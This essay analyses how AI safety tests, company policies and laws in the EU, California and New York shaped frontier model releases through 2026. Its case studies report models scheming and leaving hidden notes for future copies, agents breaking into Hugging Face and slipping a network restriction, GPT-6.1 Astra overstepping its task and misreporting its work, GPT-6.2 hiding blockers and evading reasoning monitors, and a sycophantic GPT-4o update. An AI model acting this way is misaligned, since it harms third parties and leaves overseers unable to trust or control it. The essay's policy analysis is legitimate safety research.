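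The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. The 2025 policy had two levels, and a model reached the lower one if it could fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this level, but that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached it, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The July version has no threshold for an entry-level researcher. However, the lower level mainly obliged Anthropic to make a case about the risk of misaligned models. It had already volunteered to report on that risk for Opus 4.6, and its regular risk reports now cover it.

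The remaining level is twice the usual rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms each normally improve models threefold in a year, together they improve them 3 × 3 = 9 times, and at double the rate they would improve them 9 × 9 = 81 times.

In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which progress would have slowed to half its normal rate, but AI tools bring it back up to normal. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. It argued that there could be good reason to expect a steady trend to stay steady, and that it had written the threshold to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. This is a reasonable definition of runaway acceleration, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold.

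In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, which made testing how persuasive its models are voluntary, as Fortune reported. OpenAI thought that much of the problem needed solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

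OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical-level abilities in Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, work on Astra remained on hold until it met stricter security controls. OpenAI did restrict its work, but it was still revising its rules for a Critical model when it might already have had one.

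The companies wrote the early thresholds as guesses, which is a good general defence. When Anthropic published its first policy, its models were essentially chatbots. Anthropic says it later found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

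Developers need to revise their policies to correct mistakes, and some revisions have made the policies stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added the threshold for AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave much more attention to misaligned models inside the company.

The company that wants to release the model also decides whether the old threshold was a mistake. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the policy and has to publish the change by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can complain about it but can't prevent it. A company could reduce the temptation to loosen a threshold for the sake of a release by applying the looser one only to models that it hadn't started training when it made the change.

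### What the laws add

The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to act. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Developers that sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and if a model exceeds that level they must reduce the risk before going ahead, which can mean not releasing the model. Meta refused to sign, but developers that don't sign still have to obey the act.

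Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Alfour's claim that no regulation requires action after a worrying result is wrong about Europe, at least as the law is written. But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, and the developers who sign the code propose their own limits on acceptable risk. So a company could release a dangerous model and learn months later that the Commission disagreed with its assessment.

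Alfour is closer to being right about the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The duty to follow the framework makes voluntary commitments legally binding. But the law doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. If a developer's framework commits it to little, the duty to follow it requires little. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

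A regulator might not be able to enforce every promise in Anthropic's and OpenAI's better-known safety policies, because both companies have written separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) introduced one in May, and *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy apart from its compliance documents. Companies have a sensible reason for this, since the law's definitions don't always match theirs.

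California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.0015% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single funding round in 2026. Under the European rule, a company with $20 billion in annual sales could face a $600 million fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now resembles the Californian law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before she signed the bill removed that prohibition.

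State senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. It would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers, and a certified developer could have used this as a defence if somebody sued over harm its model had caused. The certifying bodies could have demanded protections and revoked certificates, so the scheme might have given developers a strong reason to act on results. But it would also have given certified developers an official excuse when something went wrong, which is what the critics fear.

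The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no regulator can punish a company for breaking it. President Trump signed it with six technology companies, which agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported.

| Instrument | Test | Publish | Act on a bad result | Who judges | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Keeps some protections regardless; promises delay only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
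| OpenAI's framework | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | OpenAI's leadership | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | Limited | Adequate safety argument before release | An internal body | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly to the Commission | Must reduce systemic risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |
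| California's SB 53 | As the developer's framework describes | Yes | Only as the framework promises | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Yes | As in California | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | To get a certificate | As the certifier requires | As the certifier requires | Approved private bodies | Loss of the certificate |
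| White House accord | Outside audits | No legal duty | No legal duty | The companies and their auditors | None |

### Whether tests had to come before laws

Evaluators can reply, as some of Alfour's commenters did, that a law can't require action on a dangerous result until somebody knows how to test for the danger. Leicht adds a political reason for starting with tests. Politicians of all parties can support them because tests seem scientifically neutral and cost the industry little.

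Events have partly followed this plan. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. California, New York and the EU then began to require developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped to inform these laws, which is plausible because the laws resemble the policies. The American laws, though, still let developers decide when they would stop.

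Two American state legislatures did not wait for better tests before trying to require developers to hold back dangerous models. New York passed the original RAISE Act, and California passed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them, and he wanted regulation to rest on more evidence.

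These bills are evidence that legislators can act before the tests are ready. They also lend some support to the case for evaluations, because better ones could have answered part of Newsom's objection. If regulators can measure what a model can do, they have less need to regulate it by its size.

Alfour answers that testing drew people and money away from campaigning for such laws. The evidence for this is thin. Nonprofits that were worried about AI campaigned for SB 1047 in the same years that funders were expanding evaluations, so both could at least happen at the same time. A larger campaign might have changed Newsom's mind, but nobody has shown that evaluators would otherwise have joined it or been good at it.

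Leicht offers a better version of the objection, in which testing sets a precedent that makes later laws harder to pass. Evaluators raised concerns about OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI released it anyway. If o1 never caused serious harm, opponents of regulation could say that the evaluators had been wrong to worry and that the law shouldn't defer to them. Leicht thinks this argument would be mistaken, because a finding can be a fair warning about the direction of progress even if the current model is harmless. But the argument is easy to make and takes a long time to refute. A series of alarming results followed by uneventful releases would be enough to support it, even if testing diverted no money or staff.

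Anthropic's experience also counts against the hope that test results would create political will. The company had expected that crossing an important threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead its results were ambiguous, and it says its own uncertainty left it with a weak case. The ambiguity did so much damage because the law let releases continue unless somebody could show a clear danger. Better tests might have reduced the ambiguity, but under the opposite rule an ambiguous result would be a reason to wait.

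### Safety cases

OpenAI proposed something like the opposite rule on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

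Missing evidence can stop a developer under a safety case, but not necessarily under a threshold policy. Suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but its developer can't tell whether it was trying. Under a threshold policy, the developer may conclude that the model hasn't crossed the line and carry on. Under a safety case, the developer has to explain why the low score is credible, or find another reason to think the model is safe, such as strict limits on what the model can access. If the developer can't do either, it has no case and has to stop. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Alfour wants, although he asks for proof beyond doubt and OpenAI doesn't.

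The proposal also covers the period before release, which partly answers Alfour's complaint that tests come too late. The Hugging Face incident in July had shown that OpenAI's models could do harm outside the company before their release. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities keep emerging in AI models. A developer has to argue for the safety of a model whose abilities it may not have discovered yet, whereas an engineer can say what loads a wing will meet. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about whether developers can justify their assumptions apply here too, but a developer that failed to justify them would now have to stop training.

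By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to the public. OpenAI said its new requirements were slowing its releases. It had also decided that the responsible way to train frontier models was without live internet access, because it couldn't yet rely on their alignment.

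OpenAI still judges its own safety cases. The Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider can reject a case and halt the training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*, an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later proposal under which all the leading developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each agreed threshold. The proposal didn't specify the thresholds or what would count as passing. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough, perhaps under national regulation. Under that arrangement, an outsider could stop OpenAI from proceeding if its safety case was inadequate.

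## Releases that test findings stopped, delayed or restricted

No outsider can veto an OpenAI or Anthropic model before its release, but both companies have changed their own plans after seeing test results. A bad result can end in one of five ways, listed here from the largest effect to the smallest:

1. Stopped: the developer never releases the model.
2. Delayed: the developer releases it later than planned.
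3. Restricted: the developer adds protections it would not otherwise have used, or lets fewer people use the model.
4. Disclosed: the developer releases the model unchanged and publishes the finding.
5. Untested: the developer releases the model with tests missing or cut short.

A release can be both delayed and restricted, as when a company holds a model back for a month and then limits who can use it. All the cases below involve a stop, a delay or a restriction, so they can't show how often a bad test result changes a company's release plans.

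To credit a test with changing a release, we need to know who ran it, whether the developer said the finding was the reason, and what else could explain the decision. A company short of computing power might limit access to a new model anyway. One that has just had an embarrassing security failure might slow down whatever its tests show. Leicht pointed out that announcing a product is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. The developer's explanation is therefore not enough by itself. It is more convincing if the company changed something that specifically addresses the finding, or gave up something it would rather have kept.

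The public record could overstate or understate how often test findings stop, delay or restrict releases. Companies like to advertise their restraint, but they have little reason to mention delaying a model that nobody outside the company was expecting.

### Claude Opus 4

Two separate findings affected Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The better known came from Apollo Research, which tested an early version that Anthropic had provided. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived people so often that it advised against releasing that version, even for use inside the company. In Apollo's simulations, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms.

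Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version of the model. It said its own staff had noticed similar problems in early versions, mostly because the model was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had largely fixed them. It was confident that the released version was no more worrying in this respect than its predecessors.

Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Anthropic's model is about as close as an outside evaluator has come to saying no to a release, but its effect is unclear. Developers don't normally sell early versions, so customers were unlikely to get this one anyway. If Anthropic had already seen the same fault, it would probably have fixed it without Apollo, though Apollo may still have made the problem look more urgent. The public also learned from the advice how bad the early version had been, which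 Anthropic might have described more gently on its own.

The other finding, about biological and chemical weapons, had a clearer effect. After its tests, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the company's stricter ASL-3 protections. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but applied them as a precaution. They included better security against theft and automatic systems that block a narrow range of dangerous answers. Ordinary customers could still use the model, so the release was restricted only in which answers they could get.

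Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these protections. The difference between the models' test results explains this decision better than publicity does, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced the protections for both. Anthropic had long been preparing the protections, though, and would presumably have switched them on for some later model, so the test results determined the timing.

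### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added continuous monitoring.

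OpenAI had expected this. In its April 2025 report on o3, it described its models as close to the threshold, and it later said that in June 2025 it had set out the safeguards, outside expertise and security it would need once a model reached it. A series of tests, rather than one surprising result, gave the company some warning, and it used the time to build protections. This is roughly how Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to use their forecasts.

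Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute looked for ways around the biological safeguards, and OpenAI repaired weaknesses that the institute reported. The release went ahead with somewhat stronger protections than it would otherwise have had. Outside testers are more likely to get a weakness repaired than a launch cancelled, because a repair takes the developer little effort and spares it embarrassment later.

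### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. The company's own testing had shown that the model could find serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic instead gave access to selected companies and organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools.

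Anthropic said it restricted its most capable model because of the model's abilities, but that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. This could be evidence that developers do more than they promise, though a critic could object that Anthropic was equally free to sell the model to everyone.

Anthropic may also have had other motives for limiting the release. Large models are expensive to run, and a company without enough computing power for all its customers has a good reason to start with a few. News that a model was too good at hacking to release to the public also made Anthropic look far ahead of its rivals. But a shortage of computing power wouldn't explain why Anthropic chose people who defend software and asked them to look for flaws. That choice fits the test finding, although several of the defenders were also very large technology companies that Anthropic would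 have wanted as customers anyway.

### GPT-6 Astra

The events around GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 are better documented, because OpenAI published updates at the time. On 6 August its staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The evidence was a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, but it acted before they had reported anything.

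OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported this as a slowdown in the release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The link between this change and the test is unusually clear, because Sol didn't get the extra requirement and so a general tightening of security can't explain it.

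The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which review the model's actions and visible reasoning. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seemed to have broken a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because staff hadn't yet moved them to more secure systems. The extra computing and delays make publicity a less likely explanation, since a company that only wanted attention could have made the announcement without taking these steps.

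OpenAI spent the rest of August testing whether Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a private benchmark that replaced the browser benchmark, whose flaws Astra might already have learned about. The replacement used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs the code on web pages. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less output, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise led by experts, Astra combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

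Two days later OpenAI released the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra* said a limited set of organisations would get access first, and all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI planned to extend them later to people doing defensive work.

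For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set a stricter limit for accounts it considered risky. A monitor could also interrupt the model mid-task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

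Astra therefore counts as both delayed and restricted, but the delay is hard to measure. OpenAI said it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the launch, and some of that time would have gone on ordinary preparations anyway. OpenAI didn't say when it had originally planned to release the model.

The other obvious explanation for OpenAI's precautions is the July attack on Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI said it had used what it learned from the attack to protect the new model, and it might have added the monitor for unauthorised actions even if Astra had been poor at hacking. The attack is a weaker explanation for the limits on cybersecurity functions. Nobody outside OpenAI had misused a model to carry it out, so restricting what customers could ask for would have been an odd response to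 that incident alone. It is most reasonable to credit the test with the limits on access and the extra monitoring of Astra, and both the test and the incident with the delay.

Outside evaluators don't seem to have caused any of this. The UK institute and Apollo Research both tested Astra's alignment, and OpenAI published their findings in the system card, but the company had already decided to slow down based on its own results.

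### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI also paused training twice that summer and autumn. People easily confuse those pauses with the changes that followed tests, partly because they overlapped.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Stopped research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet, then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the incident |
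| 7 August | Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security, and monitored all of Astra's tool use | Test results |
| Until 28 August | Held back a large training run for future versions of Astra | The incident and the test results |
| After 20 September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An incident during training |
| Late September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results |

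OpenAI did not always separate its reasons for slowing down. In its August post, it cited both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. In its September post, it described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The company stopped some research jobs immediately after the attack, so it would probably have paused some training even without the evidence about Astra.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability, but the score on that evaluation gave no warning. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. Fortune also reported that an unreleased, unnamed model had played a key part and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. That model may never reach the public, but the harm it did to another company is what counted against it, and a test is supposed to give warning before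 such harm occurs.

The attack led OpenAI to build a new decoy test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation. The next model, Astra, had a perfect record on the test, and the company used that as one of its arguments for releasing the model.

The September pause began with a smaller failure on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert came within the 30 minutes OpenAI had aimed for in August. If it was one of the most serious alerts, the shutdown took longer than the half hour staff were supposed to have. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

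### GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after that incident, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for longer tasks with less human help. This is the clearest case of a test finding that stopped a release, and the finding was about the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

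Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It went beyond its assigned task without checking first and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. NDTV Profit added that it tried to use outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work, and OpenAI turned it down for that reason. Jain, who described safety as a trade-off, also said the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard. The two results may be connected, because a model that keeps going is more useful but can get past an obstacle by doing something the user never allowed.

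OpenAI gave the test results as its reason, and several details support that explanation. Jain described specific faults. The timing was also awkward for having one fewer product, because the news came out the day before the company's conference for software developers, while it was raising money.

Other pressures may also have made OpenAI stricter than usual. It had just disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents reached systems they shouldn't have, so another agent that exceeded its instructions would have been especially embarrassing. Sam Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier that month, and releasing a model with known faults would have made him look insincere. The test still mattered, because without it the company wouldn't have known that this model was worse than the last one. A company under such pressure may be more likely to act on a bad result.

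Outsiders can't tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed, because the press accounts give no scores and Jain didn't say what standard the model had to meet. The decision doesn't seem to have depended on a published capability threshold. The earlier Astra had already gone on sale at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.1 Astra was faulted on obedience and honesty.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1, but this only delayed the next version of Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned. OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their access to the internet. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected GPT-6.1 or a model OpenAI trained separately.

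The wait may not have hurt OpenAI much. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results on demanding tasks with less output, and therefore at a lower cost. If OpenAI already expected to have a better product within weeks, dropping the flawed GPT-6.1 was an easier decision than it looked. Still, the company could have released GPT-6.1 in October and replaced it in November.

GPT-6.2's test results also raise the question of whether OpenAI lowered its standard for release. Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Problems with honest reporting to users were one of the two reasons OpenAI did not release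 GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse in this respect, or perhaps OpenAI accepted the fault this time because GPT-6.2 stayed within its instructions. Nobody outside the company can tell which without GPT-6.1's scores.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its similar alignment scores less reassuring. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI was losing ground, because tests should get harder as models improve. His argument depends on whether the tests got harder between the two models, but his worry about evaluation awareness applies even if they did.

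Testing led to smaller changes in GPT-6.2 before its release. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so it adjusted what both new models would refuse. Mowshowitz thought this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. Such adjustments get much less attention than a cancelled launch, but they may be the most common way findings affect a release.

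### Alfour's claim about outside evaluations

The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent cases had already happened when Alfour wrote that he knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to act, and no model that had been blocked, postponed or constrained before release. He is right that nobody forced either company, since Apollo could only advise Anthropic and the UK institute could only report weaknesses to OpenAI.

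Alfour's claim that no model was constrained is weaker. The UK institute's findings led OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, which limited what people could get out of it. Alfour may not count fixes of that size, but his claim, taken literally, wrongly implies that outside testers achieved nothing before release. Apollo's advice about Opus 4 is a more doubtful counterexample, because Anthropic says it had found the same problem itself.

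The Astra cases came after his essay, but they don't refute what he said about outsiders, because OpenAI's own staff produced the findings that delayed GPT-6 Astra and stopped GPT-6.1. Anthropic also based its decision about Mythos Preview on its own testing, so that decision doesn't refute him either, whether it came before or after the essay. Nearly a year and a half after Apollo advised against releasing the early version of Opus 4, there was still no clear example of a developer cancelling a launch because an outside evaluator had told it to.

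The same cases do count against the broader premise that developers ignore bad results. Suppose a developer acts on bad results only one time in ten. By the earlier formula, 16*q* − 11*w*, testing is still worth 1.6 if nobody would have stopped the untested model, and 0.5 if there was a one in ten chance that somebody would. A few cases of developers acting on bad results are therefore enough to make testing useful, unless untested models had a good chance of being blocked.

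Most of the influence of outside testing may be invisible, because a developer that expects outsiders to examine a model and publish what they find would fix the worst problems first. Audits are supposed to work this way in other industries. But none of the developers in these cases gave this as a reason, and a company that wants to avoid bad publicity would have a motive to fix the same problems without any outside test.

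The largest changes followed tests that the companies ran themselves and had strong reasons to fund without donors. A grant could still have helped if it paid for methods that the companies then used. For example, OpenAI used public benchmarks to assess Astra, but it also needed a private benchmark and the work of its own experts.

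## Releases that went ahead despite findings or with little testing

Developers have also released models after a tester raised a warning, or after giving testers little time. Critics of evaluations often cite these releases, but how strongly each one supports their argument depends on what the developer did with its test results.

If testers find a fault and the company releases the model anyway, the test has failed to prevent the release. Thomas Barnes worried about this case, which had a value of 0 in the worked example. In a different case, some of the company's staff want to hold a model back, but others win the argument by pointing to its good scores. The company has then used the scores to justify the release, and if they were misleading, it would have done better without them. Critics who say that testing makes the world less safe need examples of this second case rather than examples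 of ignored warnings.

Showing that evaluations were used to justify a release is harder. It requires evidence that someone cited the results as a reason for the release, and some reason to think the release would otherwise have met resistance. Good scores in a system card aren't enough, because a company that had already decided to release the model would publish the same scores.

### Short tests and late reports

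GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was among the least tested of these releases. That July, the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure in time for the launch. The procedure was meant to catch catastrophic abilities, such as teaching people to build bioweapons. The Post cited three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. They said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

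OpenAI spent a single week on safety testing for GPT-4o, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A member of its preparedness team acknowledged that OpenAI had "squeezed" the schedule and said the company was rethinking its whole approach. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners.

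OpenAI also reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tried to make GPT-4o misbehave between early March and late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and continuing for more than a month after it. Both accounts can be true, because the complaint about the single week concerned the formal check for catastrophic abilities.

A week of testing might be enough for a model that is obviously far from dangerous. The party invitations are more worrying, because they suggest that OpenAI had decided to launch before it had any results. Shevlane and colleagues had advised developers not to promise a model by a particular date, so that a bad result could still delay the release.

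It is less clear whether OpenAI used the tests to justify the release. The company had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously, and hurried testing let it say it had kept that promise. But the promise was voluntary, and there is no sign that anyone would have stopped GPT-4o if OpenAI had skipped the tests. The case mostly shows that OpenAI gave its tests little chance to affect the release.

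Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. It had earlier promised to publish such reports for important new models, and critics complained that this one was missing. Google said the first version was experimental, but the public could use it, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk.

Google can't have used an unpublished report to reassure the public, though good results may have reassured its own managers. The delay mattered because people were already using the model while outsiders couldn't check those results. Reed and colleagues later examined the chemical and biological scores and found that the model looked more capable than Google DeepMind's own chart had suggested.

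### A warning that lost to good scores

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest evidence that good test results can override a warning. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and gave an unusually frank account of the decision to release it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

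OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that the new measure, together with other changes that had looked good individually, had weakened the main reward that limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, as well as its usual safety tests. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated test results were generally good, and the users liked the update. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off.

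The testers' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and its test results, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

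OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the judgment of people who had talked to the model.

Some invented numbers show why the user trial deserved so little weight. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour. Testers say that something feels off about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones, so their warning multiplies the odds of a fault by four:

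1:9 × 4 = 4:9, or about a 31% chance of a fault.

Now suppose that trial users like 80% of sound updates but 90% of faulty ones, because the fault is flattery and people enjoy being flattered. A good trial then raises the odds a little further:

4:9 × 0.9/0.8 = 4.5:9, or about 33%.

OpenAI discounted the warning because the trial went well, but it should have expected roughly that result from a model that flatters people. A test can justify a release only if a faulty model would tend to do worse on it.

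The critics can fairly cite this case, since OpenAI says it considered withholding the update and released it because of the good results. But the deciding result measured how much people liked a product, which is very different from the evaluations that donors fund. The warning also came from testing. Without any tests, OpenAI would have had neither the misleading numbers nor the testers' doubts, and it might well have released the update anyway, as it had released other major updates to GPT-4o over the previous year. And since OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update, the results convinced only its own managers.

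OpenAI responded by promising that behaviour problems could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. Until then it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block releases. It also added tests for sycophancy. In 2026 it roughly kept its promise when it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model gave users inaccurate accounts of its work.

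### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners who defend important software. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra classifiers (smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers). When a classifier detected a risky request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

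Anthropic judged that the underlying model could help people make known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic had previously dropped a broader wording of the threshold, a change that Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised. Under the old wording, this assessment would have been close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold.

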